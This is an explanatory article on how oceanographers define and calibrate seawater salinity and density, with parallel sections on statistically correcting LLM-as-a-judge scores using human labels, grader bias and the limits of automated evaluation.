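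For the sample from south of Tasmania, which had 134.89 micromoles of silicate per kilogram, the formula gives an anomaly of 0.0101. The density measurement gave 0.0085. The difference of 0.0016 is within the standard error of 0.0026 for that region.

To cover the rest of the ocean, the team replaced each silicate value in the atlas with the corresponding anomaly. The software stores the anomaly as a fraction of Reference Salinity on a four-degree grid and interpolates to the position and pressure the user enters. Because the anomaly is stored as a fraction, the correction shrinks towards zero when rain or river water dilutes the sea. The Pacific and Atlantic are less than four degrees apart at Panama, so the team treated that area separately to keep the software from averaging water from the two oceans. The Arctic had no density data, so the team applied the Atlantic formula there.

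Over the 811 samples, the separate fits had a standard error of 0.0048. Ignoring the anomaly would give an error of 0.0107, so the method removes about 80% of the variance. Errors in the density measurements probably contribute about 0.002, which leaves √(0.0048² − 0.002²), or 0.0044, for the imperfect relation between silicate and the anomaly. The error may be larger for new samples, because the team tested the formulas on the same samples it used to fit them. Much of the Pacific data also came from a single latitude, which is weak evidence for a factor that changes with latitude.

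McDougall and colleagues compared their results with the chemical formula based on alkalinity, carbon, nitrate and silicate. The two methods agreed to within 0.005, but nobody knew which was more accurate. They described their algorithm as a first attempt, but it matters in the far north of the Pacific, where the anomaly reaches 0.025, about twelve times the precision of a Practical Salinity measurement. Deep water there and standard water from the North Atlantic could give identical salinometer readings but differ in density by almost 0.02 kilograms per cubic metre.

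### Coasts and the Baltic

Near land, rivers add salts in proportions that differ from those in seawater, and silicate no longer predicts the anomaly. *Salinity Anomalies in Coastal and Near-Shelf Waters*, a conference abstract, gives model estimates of anomalies above 0.1 grams per kilogram on some continental shelves. Measurements in the Salish Sea, between Vancouver Island and the mainland, and further out in the north-east Pacific roughly matched the model, although some results suggested that other processes also contributed. Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Absolute Salinity of Chinese offshore waters*, cite model results in which anomalies near many of the world's rivers were up to ten times the values extrapolated from the open ocean. Few people have measured both density and conductivity in such places, so most of these numbers still depend on models.

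The Baltic is an exception, with density measurements going back to the 1960s. Its rivers carry calcium carbonate from the limestone-rich soils of the European lowlands, while those from Scandinavia flow over harder rock and bring much less. Feistel and colleagues recalculated the anomalies of 153 samples from 1966 to 1969 and fitted the line

δS_A = 0.150 × (1 − S_R / 35.16504).

The anomaly is zero for undiluted Atlantic water and grows as the share of river water increases. In the open ocean, by contrast, the anomaly shrinks as rain dilutes the water. Samples from 2006 to 2009 showed the same relation, with 0.087 in place of 0.150.

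At a Practical Salinity of 7, typical of surface water in the central Baltic, the first formula gives an anomaly of 0.120 grams per kilogram and the second gives 0.070. The same salinometer reading therefore corresponded to about 0.05 grams per kilogram less salt in 2006–2009 than forty years earlier. Feistel and colleagues could not fully explain the decrease. Rising carbon dioxide may dissolve more limestone and increase the amount of dissolved salt that rivers carry, but that would make the anomaly larger.

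The TEOS-10 software uses the 2006–2009 formula for the Baltic. Applying that formula to a reading from 1967 would underestimate the Absolute Salinity by about 0.05, if both surveys were accurate. For the open ocean, the software uses one atlas for all years, so it cannot show whether the water's composition has changed.

### Why the archives keep Practical Salinity

Absolute Salinity is the better input for calculating density, and the IOC wants scientists to use it in their papers. But the IOC strongly recommends that national databases continue to store Practical Salinity. Before the standard was complete, Working Group 127 asked oceanographers for advice on this in a consultation paper, *Improved seawater thermodynamics* (2008), which set out two options. Data centres could switch to Reference Salinity on a fixed date, perhaps 1 January 2010, or keep storing Practical Salinity and leave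 the conversion to users.

Switching would have put the archive on a scale with proper units, but it would also have mixed two kinds of salinity that look almost the same. If a data centre stored the Reference Salinity of the Tasmanian sample as Practical Salinity, the water would seem to have become saltier by 0.164, about 80 times the measurement precision. The working group had reason to expect such mistakes, since similar ones had already contaminated databases of temperature, oxygen and pressure. Under the second option, a user who forgot to convert would spoil one paper but not the archive. Instrument makers and the producers of Standard Seawater would also not have to change anything.

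IOC also objects to storing Absolute Salinity because the algorithm used to calculate it will change. If databases held only the final values, they would contain a mixture of old and new corrections after the anomaly map was improved. IOC therefore asks authors to state which software version they used. A draft decision in Alverson's *Thermodynamics and Equation of State of Seawater. TEOS-10* (2009), written for IOC's data-exchange committee, gave the same reasons for keeping Practical Salinity, and the official TEOS-10 website still recommends storing Practical Salinity.

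Oceanographers already had a similar arrangement for temperature. They store the temperature measured at depth but usually publish a calculated value that removes the effect of pressure. AI evaluators could do the same by storing each answer with the grader's original verdict and version number, and calculating corrected scores separately. If someone later found a fault in the correction, they could redo it without rerunning the evaluation.

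Practical Salinity is calculated from conductivity, temperature and pressure, so it is not quite a raw reading. IOC prefers it to conductivity because it stays the same when water only warms or sinks, and changes predictably when pure water dilutes the sample. Its calculation follows a fixed definition and, unlike the anomaly, does not depend on what chemists currently know about the water.

This arrangement also lets oceanographers improve old data. Wright and colleagues note that if oceanographers find a better value for the mass of salt in Standard Seawater, they can apply one factor to every Practical Salinity in the archives. They can do the same with a century of older chlorinity measurements, because chlorinity and Practical Salinity are proportional in Standard Seawater. Correcting for local composition also requires a record of when and where each sample was taken. For example, a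 Baltic reading from 1967 has to be corrected with the anomaly formula for the 1960s.

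## Tying the salinity scale to SI units

Oceanographers calculate Absolute Salinity and density from archived Practical Salinities, so a slow drift in the Practical Salinity scale would affect both. Routine calibration could not reveal such a drift, because each new batch of Standard Seawater resets the instruments. Seitz and colleagues therefore want to link the scale to the International System of Units (SI), which does not depend on water from any particular ocean.

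### Why the missing link matters

Physicists define the second by a microwave transition in caesium atoms, so a well-equipped laboratory can reproduce it at any time. Bottled seawater is less permanent because its raw material, production methods and manufacturer can change. Seitz and colleagues accept the usual uncertainty of 0.002 for salinities measured within a few years of each other, but not for comparisons over decades, because each link between old and new batches adds error. They concede that Standard Seawater may be more stable than they estimate, but nobody can demonstrate this without a stable reference outside the chain of batches.

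The 1978 definition of practical salinity specifies the concentration of its potassium chloride solution in grams per kilogram, which are SI units, but doesn't specify the solution's conductivity. Measuring conductivity in SI units requires calibrating the salinometer's cell with a liquid of known conductivity, which salinity laboratories don't do. Seitz and colleagues argue that if neither the seawater's conductivity nor the solution's is traceable to the SI, their ratio isn't either. The obvious reply is that the cell's effects cancel in the ratio, which laboratories can test by measuring the same liquids in different cells.

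The recipe also provides no check on the seawater's composition. The proportions of salts in the North Atlantic may shift as the ocean absorbs carbon dioxide, and the conductivity ratio on OSIL's labels would not show such a change.

### Measuring conductivity in SI units

The most direct remedy would be to measure the conductivity of every batch in SI units. A national metrology institute can calculate this from measurements of length, electrical resistance and temperature. *Verification of the metrological Reliability of Standard Seawater Calibration* (Seitz, 2017) reports a relative standard uncertainty of about 0.02% for the best conductivity standards. Near a salinity of 35, that corresponds to about 0.008 in salinity.

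That is too coarse for oceanography. *Metrological challenges for measurements of key climatological observables* (Feistel, Wielgosz and colleagues, 2016) states that routine research and monitoring require an uncertainty of 0.002 grams per kilogram. Climate studies of the deep ocean need even smaller uncertainties. *Ultra high-resolution seawater density sensor based on a refractive index measurement* reports that salinity in the deep western North Pacific changes by only about 0.0002 grams per kilogram over 100 kilometres from north to south.

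Comparisons between laboratories confirm that tracing salinity to the SI is hard. In the first, CCQM-P111, laboratories measured slightly diluted North Atlantic water and reported salinities traceable to the SI. (CCQM is the committee of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, BIPM, that organises comparisons in chemistry.) In *CCQM-P111 study on traceable determination of practical salinity and mass fraction*, Seitz, Spitzer and Brown (2010) reported a reference value of 34.967 with a relative standard uncertainty of 0.03%, or about 0.010 in salinity. This is about five times the uncertainty of an ordinary salinometer reading, but they concluded that no one could then guarantee better long-term comparability.

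The next comparison used Standard Seawater itself. In late 2012, Germany's metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), sent bottles of batch P154 to national institutes, which measured the conductivity at 15 and 25 °C. Fifteen institutes enrolled and 13 reported results. Durbiano, Orrù and colleagues (2014), in *Report of key comparison CCQM-K105*, give values at 15 °C from 4.2766 to 4.2919 siemens per metre, a spread equivalent to about 0.14 in salinity. PTB found that the bottles differed by only about 0.001%, too little to explain the spread.

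The median at 15 °C was 4.2892, with a 95% interval from 4.2877 to 4.2907. Half the width of that interval corresponds to about 0.013 in salinity, roughly 30 times the uncertainty that OSIL claims for a new label. A standard test also showed that the institutes' results disagreed by more than their stated uncertainties could explain. The organisers left one institute out of the median because its cell had faulty contacts. To make the remaining results consistent, they would have had to drop two more institutes at 25 °C and a different two at 15 °C. Several institutes had probably underestimated their uncertainties.

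Conductivity is difficult to measure even in simpler liquids. BIPM reports that in a later comparison using two potassium chloride solutions, most results agreed with the reference values, but some institutes' results deviated enough to require a review of their methods.

### A ratio that depends on the instrument

This would matter little if the conductance ratio were the same in every cell. According to Seitz, laboratories had tested that only once, when three of them determined the potassium chloride concentration for the 1978 scale. Later comparisons of Practical Salinity could not test it because everyone had calibrated with Standard Seawater and so compared seawater only with other seawater.

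PTB organised a new test, CCQM-P142, with 20 institutions: 15 metrology institutes, three oceanographic laboratories, OSIL and a salinometer manufacturer. Each received seawater with salinities of about 7, 19 and 35, and a potassium chloride solution of about 32 grams per kilogram. They had to measure all the liquids on one system without recalibrating it in between, at 15 °C and if possible at three other temperatures. PTB then calculated all the ratios in the same way.

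Readings from two of the laboratories at 15 °C show how much the ratio removes and how much it leaves. (The ratios are below 1 because the potassium chloride solution conducted better than the seawater.)

| | Seawater, salinity about 35 | Potassium chloride | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 41.9011 | 43.7072 | 0.95868 |
| Laboratory 17 | 362.008 | 377.511 | 0.95893 |

The second laboratory's readings are more than eight times as large as the first's, mainly because its cell has a different shape. Taking the ratio removes nearly all of this difference. But the remaining gap of 0.00026 is equivalent to about 0.01 in salinity, and the laboratories' stated uncertainties explain less than half of it.

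Seitz used the expanded uncertainty of the median ratio to summarise the agreement at each temperature. The results for seawater with a salinity of about 35 follow.

| Temperature | Expanded uncertainty of the median | Approximate equivalent in salinity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 0.021% | 0.008 |
| 15 °C | 0.011% | 0.004 |
| 21 °C (all Autosal salinometers) | 0.001% | 0.0004 |
| 25 °C | 0.014% | 0.005 |
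| 35 °C | 0.026% | 0.010 |

At 15 °C, the temperature at which the scale is defined, the uncertainty is about ten times that of a Standard Seawater label. It is also no smaller than the uncertainty metrology institutes claim for conductivity in SI units, although the purpose of the ratio is to make it smaller. Leaving out the less experienced institutes made little difference.

The exception is the measurements at 21 °C, which all came from one model of salinometer, the Guildline Autosal 8400B. Instruments of the same design can agree closely because they have the same errors. Only three laboratories measured at that temperature, so the figure of 0.001% is uncertain, but it matches earlier comparisons in which most laboratories used Guildline instruments.

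Seitz attributes the differences between designs mainly to the electrodes. Ions collect at the metal surface and a little charge leaks across it, which distorts the measured conductance by an amount that depends on the cell, the electrical signal and the liquid. The distortion cancels from the ratio only if it is the same fraction of both conductances. If a cell reads 0.05% too high in seawater and 0.04% too high in potassium chloride, the ratio is 0.01% too high, which adds 0.004 to the salinity.

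One participant used a different make of commercial salinometer, which performs about as well as the Autosal in ordinary salinity comparisons, but the conductance ratio it measured deviated significantly from the median. The problem had gone unnoticed because Standard Seawater and ocean water distort the instrument's readings almost equally, so the error nearly cancels when an operator calibrates with one and measures the other. The distortion matters when someone compares seawater with potassium chloride, which in practice happens when OSIL calibrates a new batch of Standard Seawater.

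OSIL does this on a modified Autosal, so the scale depends on one producer and one type of instrument. If Guildline stopped making Autosals, or OSIL closed and another company took over, new labels could shift by several thousandths even if everyone followed the 1978 recipe. A shift of 0.004 would equal more than 60 years of the freshening that Uchida and co-workers found in the deep water at station K2. Oceanographers could correct for the shift if they compared the old and new systems while both were running, but not if the old one shut down without warning. AI evaluators face a similar risk when they rely on one company's model as a grader, since the company may withdraw it.

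The three laboratories that worked on the 1978 scale used cells of different designs and still agreed closely, so the 2017 results don't rule out such agreement. But it took considerable effort, and a metrology institute that had to replace OSIL at short notice could not count on achieving it.

Agreement between the Autosals also worsened in fresher water, from 0.001% at a salinity of 35 to 0.004% at 19 and 0.007% at 7. This is a concern for probes too, because technicians often calibrate them near 35 and then use them in fresher or saltier seas. Le Menn, Nair and colleagues (*Conductivity Calibration*, 2025) organised a comparison in which laboratories calibrated a commercial probe at several salinities, to test whether a calibration at 35 is valid at other salinities.

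### Density as a second reference

Density offers a way around the problem because laboratories can measure it in SI units to a few parts per million. Seitz and colleagues propose that the producer of Standard Seawater measure the density of each batch and assign K15 from a fixed relation between density and conductivity ratio. Oceanographers would still calibrate with bottled seawater and report Practical Salinity, so their archives would remain continuous. If the producer also kept comparing the seawater with potassium chloride, it would have two independent values for each batch.

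The two values would disagree if either the seawater or the potassium chloride solution changed. If North Atlantic water came to contain an extra 0.01 grams of sea salt per kilogram at the same conductivity ratio, the K15 on the label would stay the same, but the density would rise by about 7.5 grams per cubic metre. If instead an impurity made the potassium chloride solution conduct too well, the K15 would be too low and the seawater's density would not change.

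Density alone cannot always distinguish these cases, so someone would also have to analyse the water. Seitz and colleagues recommend measuring chlorinity from time to time, because it is no longer measured routinely. Metrology institutes have begun to compare their methods for this. BIPM's *Mass fraction of chloride in seawater* (2024) reports a comparison led by China's National Institute of Metrology that also covered sulfate, bromide, nitrate and phosphate.

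In 2011, Seitz and colleagues called their idea of tying salinity to SI units through density "still immature". The TEOS-10 density equation had an estimated uncertainty of at least 8 grams per cubic metre, equivalent to about 0.01 in salinity. To match a salinometer, a density measurement has to be accurate to about 2 grams per cubic metre of seawater, which weighs more than a tonne.

Schmidt, Seitz and colleagues (2018), in *The density–salinity relation of standard seawater*, achieved this with a vibrating-tube densimeter. They measured seawater and pure water alternately and calculated

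seawater density = known density of water + (seawater reading − water reading).

Comparing seawater's density with that of pure water cancels any drift common to both readings, just as a salinometer's bias cancels in the conductivity ratio K15. The known density of pure water, which has an uncertainty of 1 gram per cubic metre at atmospheric pressure, links the measurement to the SI.

The samples came from OSIL and had salinities from 5 to 35. At this level of accuracy, Schmidt and colleagues had to correct for three effects that oceanographers normally ignore:

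- Glass had dissolved into the seawater during storage. The silicate in one batch had risen from about 16 to 60 micromoles per kilogram in less than five years. Corrections for dissolved glass reached 3 grams per cubic metre.
- OSIL had diluted the samples with purified tap water, which contains less of the heavy isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen than seawater does. This required corrections of up to 2.5 grams.
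- The amount of dissolved air did not match the measurement temperature, because the samples had absorbed it at 20 °C. This required corrections of up to 1.5 grams.

The resulting equation gives density to within 2 grams per cubic metre, or salinity to within 0.003, for temperatures from 5 to 35 °C at atmospheric pressure. At high pressure the uncertainty in salinity is 0.008, but this hardly matters for a bottled standard.

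The new densities are up to 15 grams per cubic metre lower than those from TEOS-10, well beyond the 8 grams that TEOS-10 allows for. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the error lies in the 1970s measurements on which TEOS-10 is based. Some of those samples stood in open vessels, where evaporation could have made them denser. The densimeter also used a magnet to hold a glass float in place, and they calculate that a shift of only 3 micrometres between the magnet and its coil could have caused an error of 10 grams. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from published descriptions and did not test the original instrument.

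The discrepancy shows that a density measurement gives a stable salinity only if everyone uses the same equation to convert it. If the new measurements are right, the TEOS-10 equation gives salinities that are too low by up to 0.02. Switching from one value to another could look like a change in the ocean, as with the fixed mass of salt in TEOS-10.

### Short-term precision and long-term stability

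For comparisons over a few years, the conductivity ratio is far better than density. The label on a new bottle is uncertain by 0.0004, whereas a density measurement gives a salinity uncertain by at least 0.003. If producers replaced the potassium chloride comparison with density, as Seitz and colleagues suggested, the labels of successive batches would probably scatter more. It would be safer to keep assigning K15 from potassium chloride and publish the density as a check. Feistel and colleagues, including one from OSIL, wrote in 2016 that density could certify the salinity of Standard Seawater or at least check it.

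Such a check would take decades to detect a small drift. If the density of each of two batches is uncertain by 2 grams per cubic metre, the difference between them is uncertain by √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 grams per cubic metre, which corresponds to almost 0.004 in salinity. The measured salinity of JAMSTEC's second reference seawater has been falling by 0.00015 a year relative to Standard Seawater. At that rate, a single pair of density measurements would need to be about 25 years apart to show which of the two waters was changing. Averaging over many batches would shorten that time, but it would reduce only the errors that vary independently from batch to batch.

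The uncertainty of density measurements need not grow with time, because densities measured in 2018 and 2068 can both be traced to SI units without a chain of batches in between. Each link in such a chain adds uncertainty, and the chain cannot rule out a steady drift that affects every batch.

Density certification was still only a proposal in 2018, when Schmidt and colleagues called for measuring the density of every freshly prepared batch. They compared the resulting record to the Keeling curve, the series of atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements that became valuable because it continued for decades. They wrote that no such record had been kept in the 40 years since the current method was introduced. The gap is hard to fill later because glass dissolves into the bottled water and raises its density, so anyone who measures an old batch has to estimate its original density.

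## Correcting an automated grader with human labels

Oceanographers want density as a second reference because nobody can routinely weigh all the salt in a sample of seawater. People who evaluate AI can sometimes directly check what they want to measure. If each answer is either right or wrong and people can tell which, a developer can ask people to mark a few hundred answers, see how often the automated grader misjudges them, and use that error rate to correct its scores on thousands of others.

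### The correction formula

A grader can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one. Its *sensitivity* is the share of right answers that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Let θ be the share of answers that are really right, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The share of answers that the grader passes is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The first term counts the right answers that pass and the second the wrong answers that slip through. Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

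θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose the grader for the medical benchmark has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and passes 2,500 of a system's 5,000 answers. The corrected rate is

(0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43.

That means about 2,143 answers are sound and 2,857 are unsound. The grader passes 1,929 of the sound answers and 571 of the unsound ones, for a total of 2,500.

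The raw rate from this grader is too high for any system whose true rate is below two-thirds, and too low for any system above that. The grader also shrinks the difference between any two systems to 0.7 times its true size, 0.7 being the denominator of the formula. For example, systems with true rates of 0.30 and 0.90 would get raw rates of 0.41 and 0.83. Statisticians call this denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes wrong answers as often as right ones, in which case no formula can recover the true rate from the raw rate.

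The same algebra can adjust a pass mark. If a developer has to show that at most 10% of answers are unsound, this grader would give a system exactly at that limit a raw failure rate of 0.10 + (0.80 − 0.10) × 0.10, or 0.17. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold this way, using error rates from a small human-labelled set.

### Uncertainty in the human-labelled set

The developer knows the sensitivity and specificity only from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how this affects the corrected rate. If the grader marks n answers, and the human-labelled set contains m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance is approximately

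[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

The first term in the brackets comes from the graded answers, and the other two come from the human labels. Dividing by J² inflates all three. The interval Lee and colleagues published also includes small adjustments that make it more reliable when there are few labels.

In the medical example, suppose physicians mark 200 more answers from the same system, chosen at random, and find 86 sound and 114 unsound. The expanded uncertainty of the corrected rate, with a coverage factor of two, is then 0.076. More than 90% of the variance comes from the human labels, so using the automated grader on a million answers instead of 5,000 would reduce the uncertainty only to 0.073. The raw rate of 0.50 has a much smaller expanded uncertainty of 0.014, but its range of 0.486 to 0.514 doesn't contain the true rate of 0.43.

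Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels. Their corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the grader's two kinds of error cancelled. They could also narrow the corrected intervals by using a pilot sample to decide how many right and how many wrong answers to include in the human-labelled set.

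They then tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. They estimated each system's win rate, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and the users' votes as the truth. With a tenth of the votes used for calibration, the correction reduced the average bias for all six systems. But the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, while the true win rates of the top two systems, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, differed by only 0.064.

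With intervals that wide, correction can make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with 100 random splits of the data and counted how often each method ranked all six systems correctly. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the corrected scores gave the right order in 37% of the splits, and the raw scores in none. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores gave the right order in 86% of the splits, and the corrected scores in only 46%. The raw ranking was already nearly right, and the correction mostly added noise from the small human-labelled set. When they used 40% of the votes for calibration, the corrected scores gave the right order more often than the raw ones, by 75% to 61%.

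### Prediction-powered inference

A developer with 200 physician labels could also ignore the grader and report that 86 of the 200 answers were sound. That gives an estimate of 0.43 with an expanded uncertainty of 0.070, slightly smaller than the 0.076 from the correction formula. The formula uses the labels only to assess the grader, although they also contain direct information about the system.

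*Prediction-powered inference* uses both. It takes the grader's average mark on the large set and adds the average difference between the human and grader marks on the small set:

estimate = mean grader mark + mean (human mark − grader mark).

On the 200 labelled answers, the grader would wrongly pass about 23 and wrongly fail about 9, so it would pass 100, compared with the physicians' 86. The average difference is −14/200, or −0.07, and the corrected estimate is 0.50 − 0.07 = 0.43. Oceanographers make a similar correction when they add an anomaly, found by measuring density, to the salinity they calculate from conductivity.

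Statisticians introduced the method under this name in 2023 as a general way to combine a few measurements with many machine-learning predictions. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports that Chaganty and colleagues had proposed essentially the same correction for automatic language metrics in 2018. The correction made human labels only about 10% more efficient with the metrics of that time.

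A later version, PPI++, gives the grader less weight when its marks correlate poorly with the human ones. At the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone. The table compares the methods for the medical example.

| Method | Expanded uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Raw grader rate, 5,000 answers | 0.014 (but wrong by 0.07) |
| Correction formula | 0.076 |
| 200 human labels alone | 0.070 |
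| Prediction-powered inference | 0.057 |
| PPI++ at the best weight | 0.051 |

The gap in interval width grows as the grader gets worse. When Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the correction formula gave intervals about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

One advantage of the formula is that the labelled answers need not be typical of the answers under test. Suppose the 200 labelled answers came from an easier set of questions, with 160 sound and 40 unsound. The grader would wrongly fail 16 and wrongly pass 8, so the average difference would be +0.04. Prediction-powered inference would raise the estimate to 0.54, further from the truth than the raw rate. The formula would still give 0.43, because the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. Lee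 and colleagues prefer it for this reason. A developer could in principle label one set of answers and publish the grader's two error rates for everyone to use on any system, much as OSIL prints a conductivity ratio on a bottle.

### When the errors depend on the system

That would work only if the grader made the same errors on every system's answers. Suppose a second system also has a true rate of 0.43, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the grader catches only 60% of them. The grader then passes

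0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.4 ≈ 0.61

of its answers. Correcting this with the first system's specificity of 0.8 gives

(0.61 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 ≈ 0.59.

The two systems are equally good, but their raw scores differ by 0.11 and their corrected scores by 0.16. The formula divides every gap by 0.7, including gaps caused by the grader. If the formula instead uses the grader's specificity on the second system, 0.6, it gives that system's correct score of 0.43.

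The same thing happens when a salinometer calibrated with Atlantic water measures water from the deep North Pacific, but that error is less than 0.1% of the salinity, while the error in the grading example is more than a third of the true rate. Oceanographers can also look up a correction for the sample's location, but there is no equivalent map for AI systems. A developer could instead group answers by a visible feature, such as length, and estimate separate error rates for each group, as Lee and colleagues suggest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its estimator that allows for this kind of variation.

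Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how far a grader's error rates can differ between two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The grader saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. An answer key let Fiedler check every estimate. On biology questions, Mistral Large, acting as the grader, passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its specificity was poor for both, at 0.40 for Qwen and 0.35 for Gemma.

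The table shows Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only Qwen's labels, as a developer might when a new model arrives.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Raw grader scores | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Formula, shared error rates | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
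| Formula, separate error rates, twice the labels | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better, but the raw scores put it well behind. The shared correction put it even further behind, with an interval far from the true difference. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated the difference at three times its true size, possibly because the labelled questions were unrepresentative by chance.

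Fiedler recommends comparing J between systems before sharing a correction. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, a clear warning against sharing. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction turned a tie into an apparent win for Qwen. The test also requires human labels for both systems, which is much of the labelling that sharing was supposed to avoid.

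The difference between two models' raw scores can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overestimated both models by nearly the same amount, so the raw difference of +0.025 almost matched the true difference of +0.026. K15 is accurate because errors cancel in the same way, but OSIL checks that its salinometer stays stable between the two readings. A developer who sees only the raw scores cannot tell whether the biases are equal.

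Both models in this experiment are small and old by late 2026, and hiding the final answer made the grader's task unusually hard. But better systems are not necessarily easier to compare. Dorner and colleagues describe a simple case in which an older model's yes-or-no answers serve as the answer key. If each newer model is right wherever the older one is right, it disagrees with the key only where it corrects one of the older model's mistakes. It loses a point for each correction, so the best model gets the lowest score.

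Error rates also depend on the grader's instructions, which commonly include a few marked examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only how many of these examples were passes. When most were passes, the measured accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, but the grader agreed with people no better than before. Examples that were mostly fails had no comparable effect. A calibration against human labels therefore applies to one grader with one set of instructions, and needs repeating if the examples change.

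The correction formula extends to more than two marks if one estimates how often the grader gives each mark for each true mark. But error rates from one marking scale cannot be assumed to hold on another. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models marking open-ended answers from 0 to 5 did not simply double their marks on a scale from 0 to 10. Agreement with the human raters was best on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale.

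### Graders that favour their own answers

A grader may be most likely to accept wrong answers when the same model wrote them. A model that makes a mistake when answering a question could well make it again when marking the answer. Its specificity would then be lower for its own answers than for other systems' answers.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) looked for such self-preference in answers to medical questions. It compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave it. Every model ranked its own answer higher. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the bias more likely comes from a preference for a certain kind of answer than from recognizing a name. However, the comparison shows only that the models disagree with the outside judges, who could share a bias of their own.

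Detailed marking criteria don't eliminate self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it on both a medical and a programming benchmark, and it grew with the length of the answer. One earlier explanation was that models favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. To test this, the study compared a grader's own answers with equally predictable ones from other models. Among the most predictable answers, the measure of self-preference was 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for medicine, where 1 would mean none. Predictability may therefore largely explain the self-preference on the medical questions.

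A grader may also favour related models, but the evidence for this is weaker. In tests of models that handle both images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model, though little in GPT-4o. Among models based on Qwen, the grader favoured its relative in 9 of 12 pairings. If each pairing were a coin toss, 9 or more would favour the relative about 7% of the time. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, checked whether its graders were more lenient towards their own model families and found no strong pattern.

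A grader's preference for its own model family may also be justified, if that family's answers really are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses the need to adjust for quality, which requires an outside standard such as human labels or checkable answers. Where a grader is biased, correcting for it can matter more than choosing efficiently what to grade. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used a Llama model to pick the top items in a ranking. Choosing comparisons more efficiently raised the share of top items it found only from 0.50 to 0.51. Correcting for bias alone raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.82.

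### How many labels a grader can save

A grader's errors may differ from one system to the next, so the safest approach is to collect human labels for each new system and use prediction-powered inference. The grader is then useful only insofar as it reduces the number of labels needed, and Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on that reduction.

Their first step is a bound that depends on the correlation ρ between the grader's marks and the human marks. However many answers the grader marks, it can make the human labels worth at most

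1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. The second step concerns a grader that is no better at marking than the system is at answering. More exactly, the share of answers on which the grader agrees with people is at least 0.5 and no greater than the system's true pass rate. Then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the factor cannot exceed two. A developer who would need 1,000 labels without the grader still needs at least 500 with it.

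An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the grader disagrees with people on 10. In the best case, the grader fails all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones, so only half of the answers it fails are wrong. The squared correlation ρ² is then 0.44, which gives a factor of 1.8. A grader that passes everything also agrees with people on 90 answers, but it saves nothing. High agreement is therefore a poor guide to how useful a grader is. Swapping "right" and "wrong" does not change the correlation, so the limit also holds for a system that gets 10% of answers right, if the grader agrees with people on between 50% and 90% of answers.

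The theorem assumes that people mark a random sample, that people and the grader both mark answers only as right or wrong, and that the estimate must be unbiased without any model of how errors depend on the question. Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to graders that report a probability instead of a verdict, though only for prediction-powered inference. If people label answers category by category instead of at random, a grader may save somewhat more human labels. But in their tests on the strongest models, the grader still rarely gained more than a factor of two over human labels chosen the same way.

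The limit can be higher when marking is much easier than answering. If the grader makes only a tenth as many errors as the system, the limit rises from two to twenty. A grader with a reliable answer key might achieve this, but one that has to judge a medical answer without a key is less likely to, especially when the system is newer and stronger than the grader.

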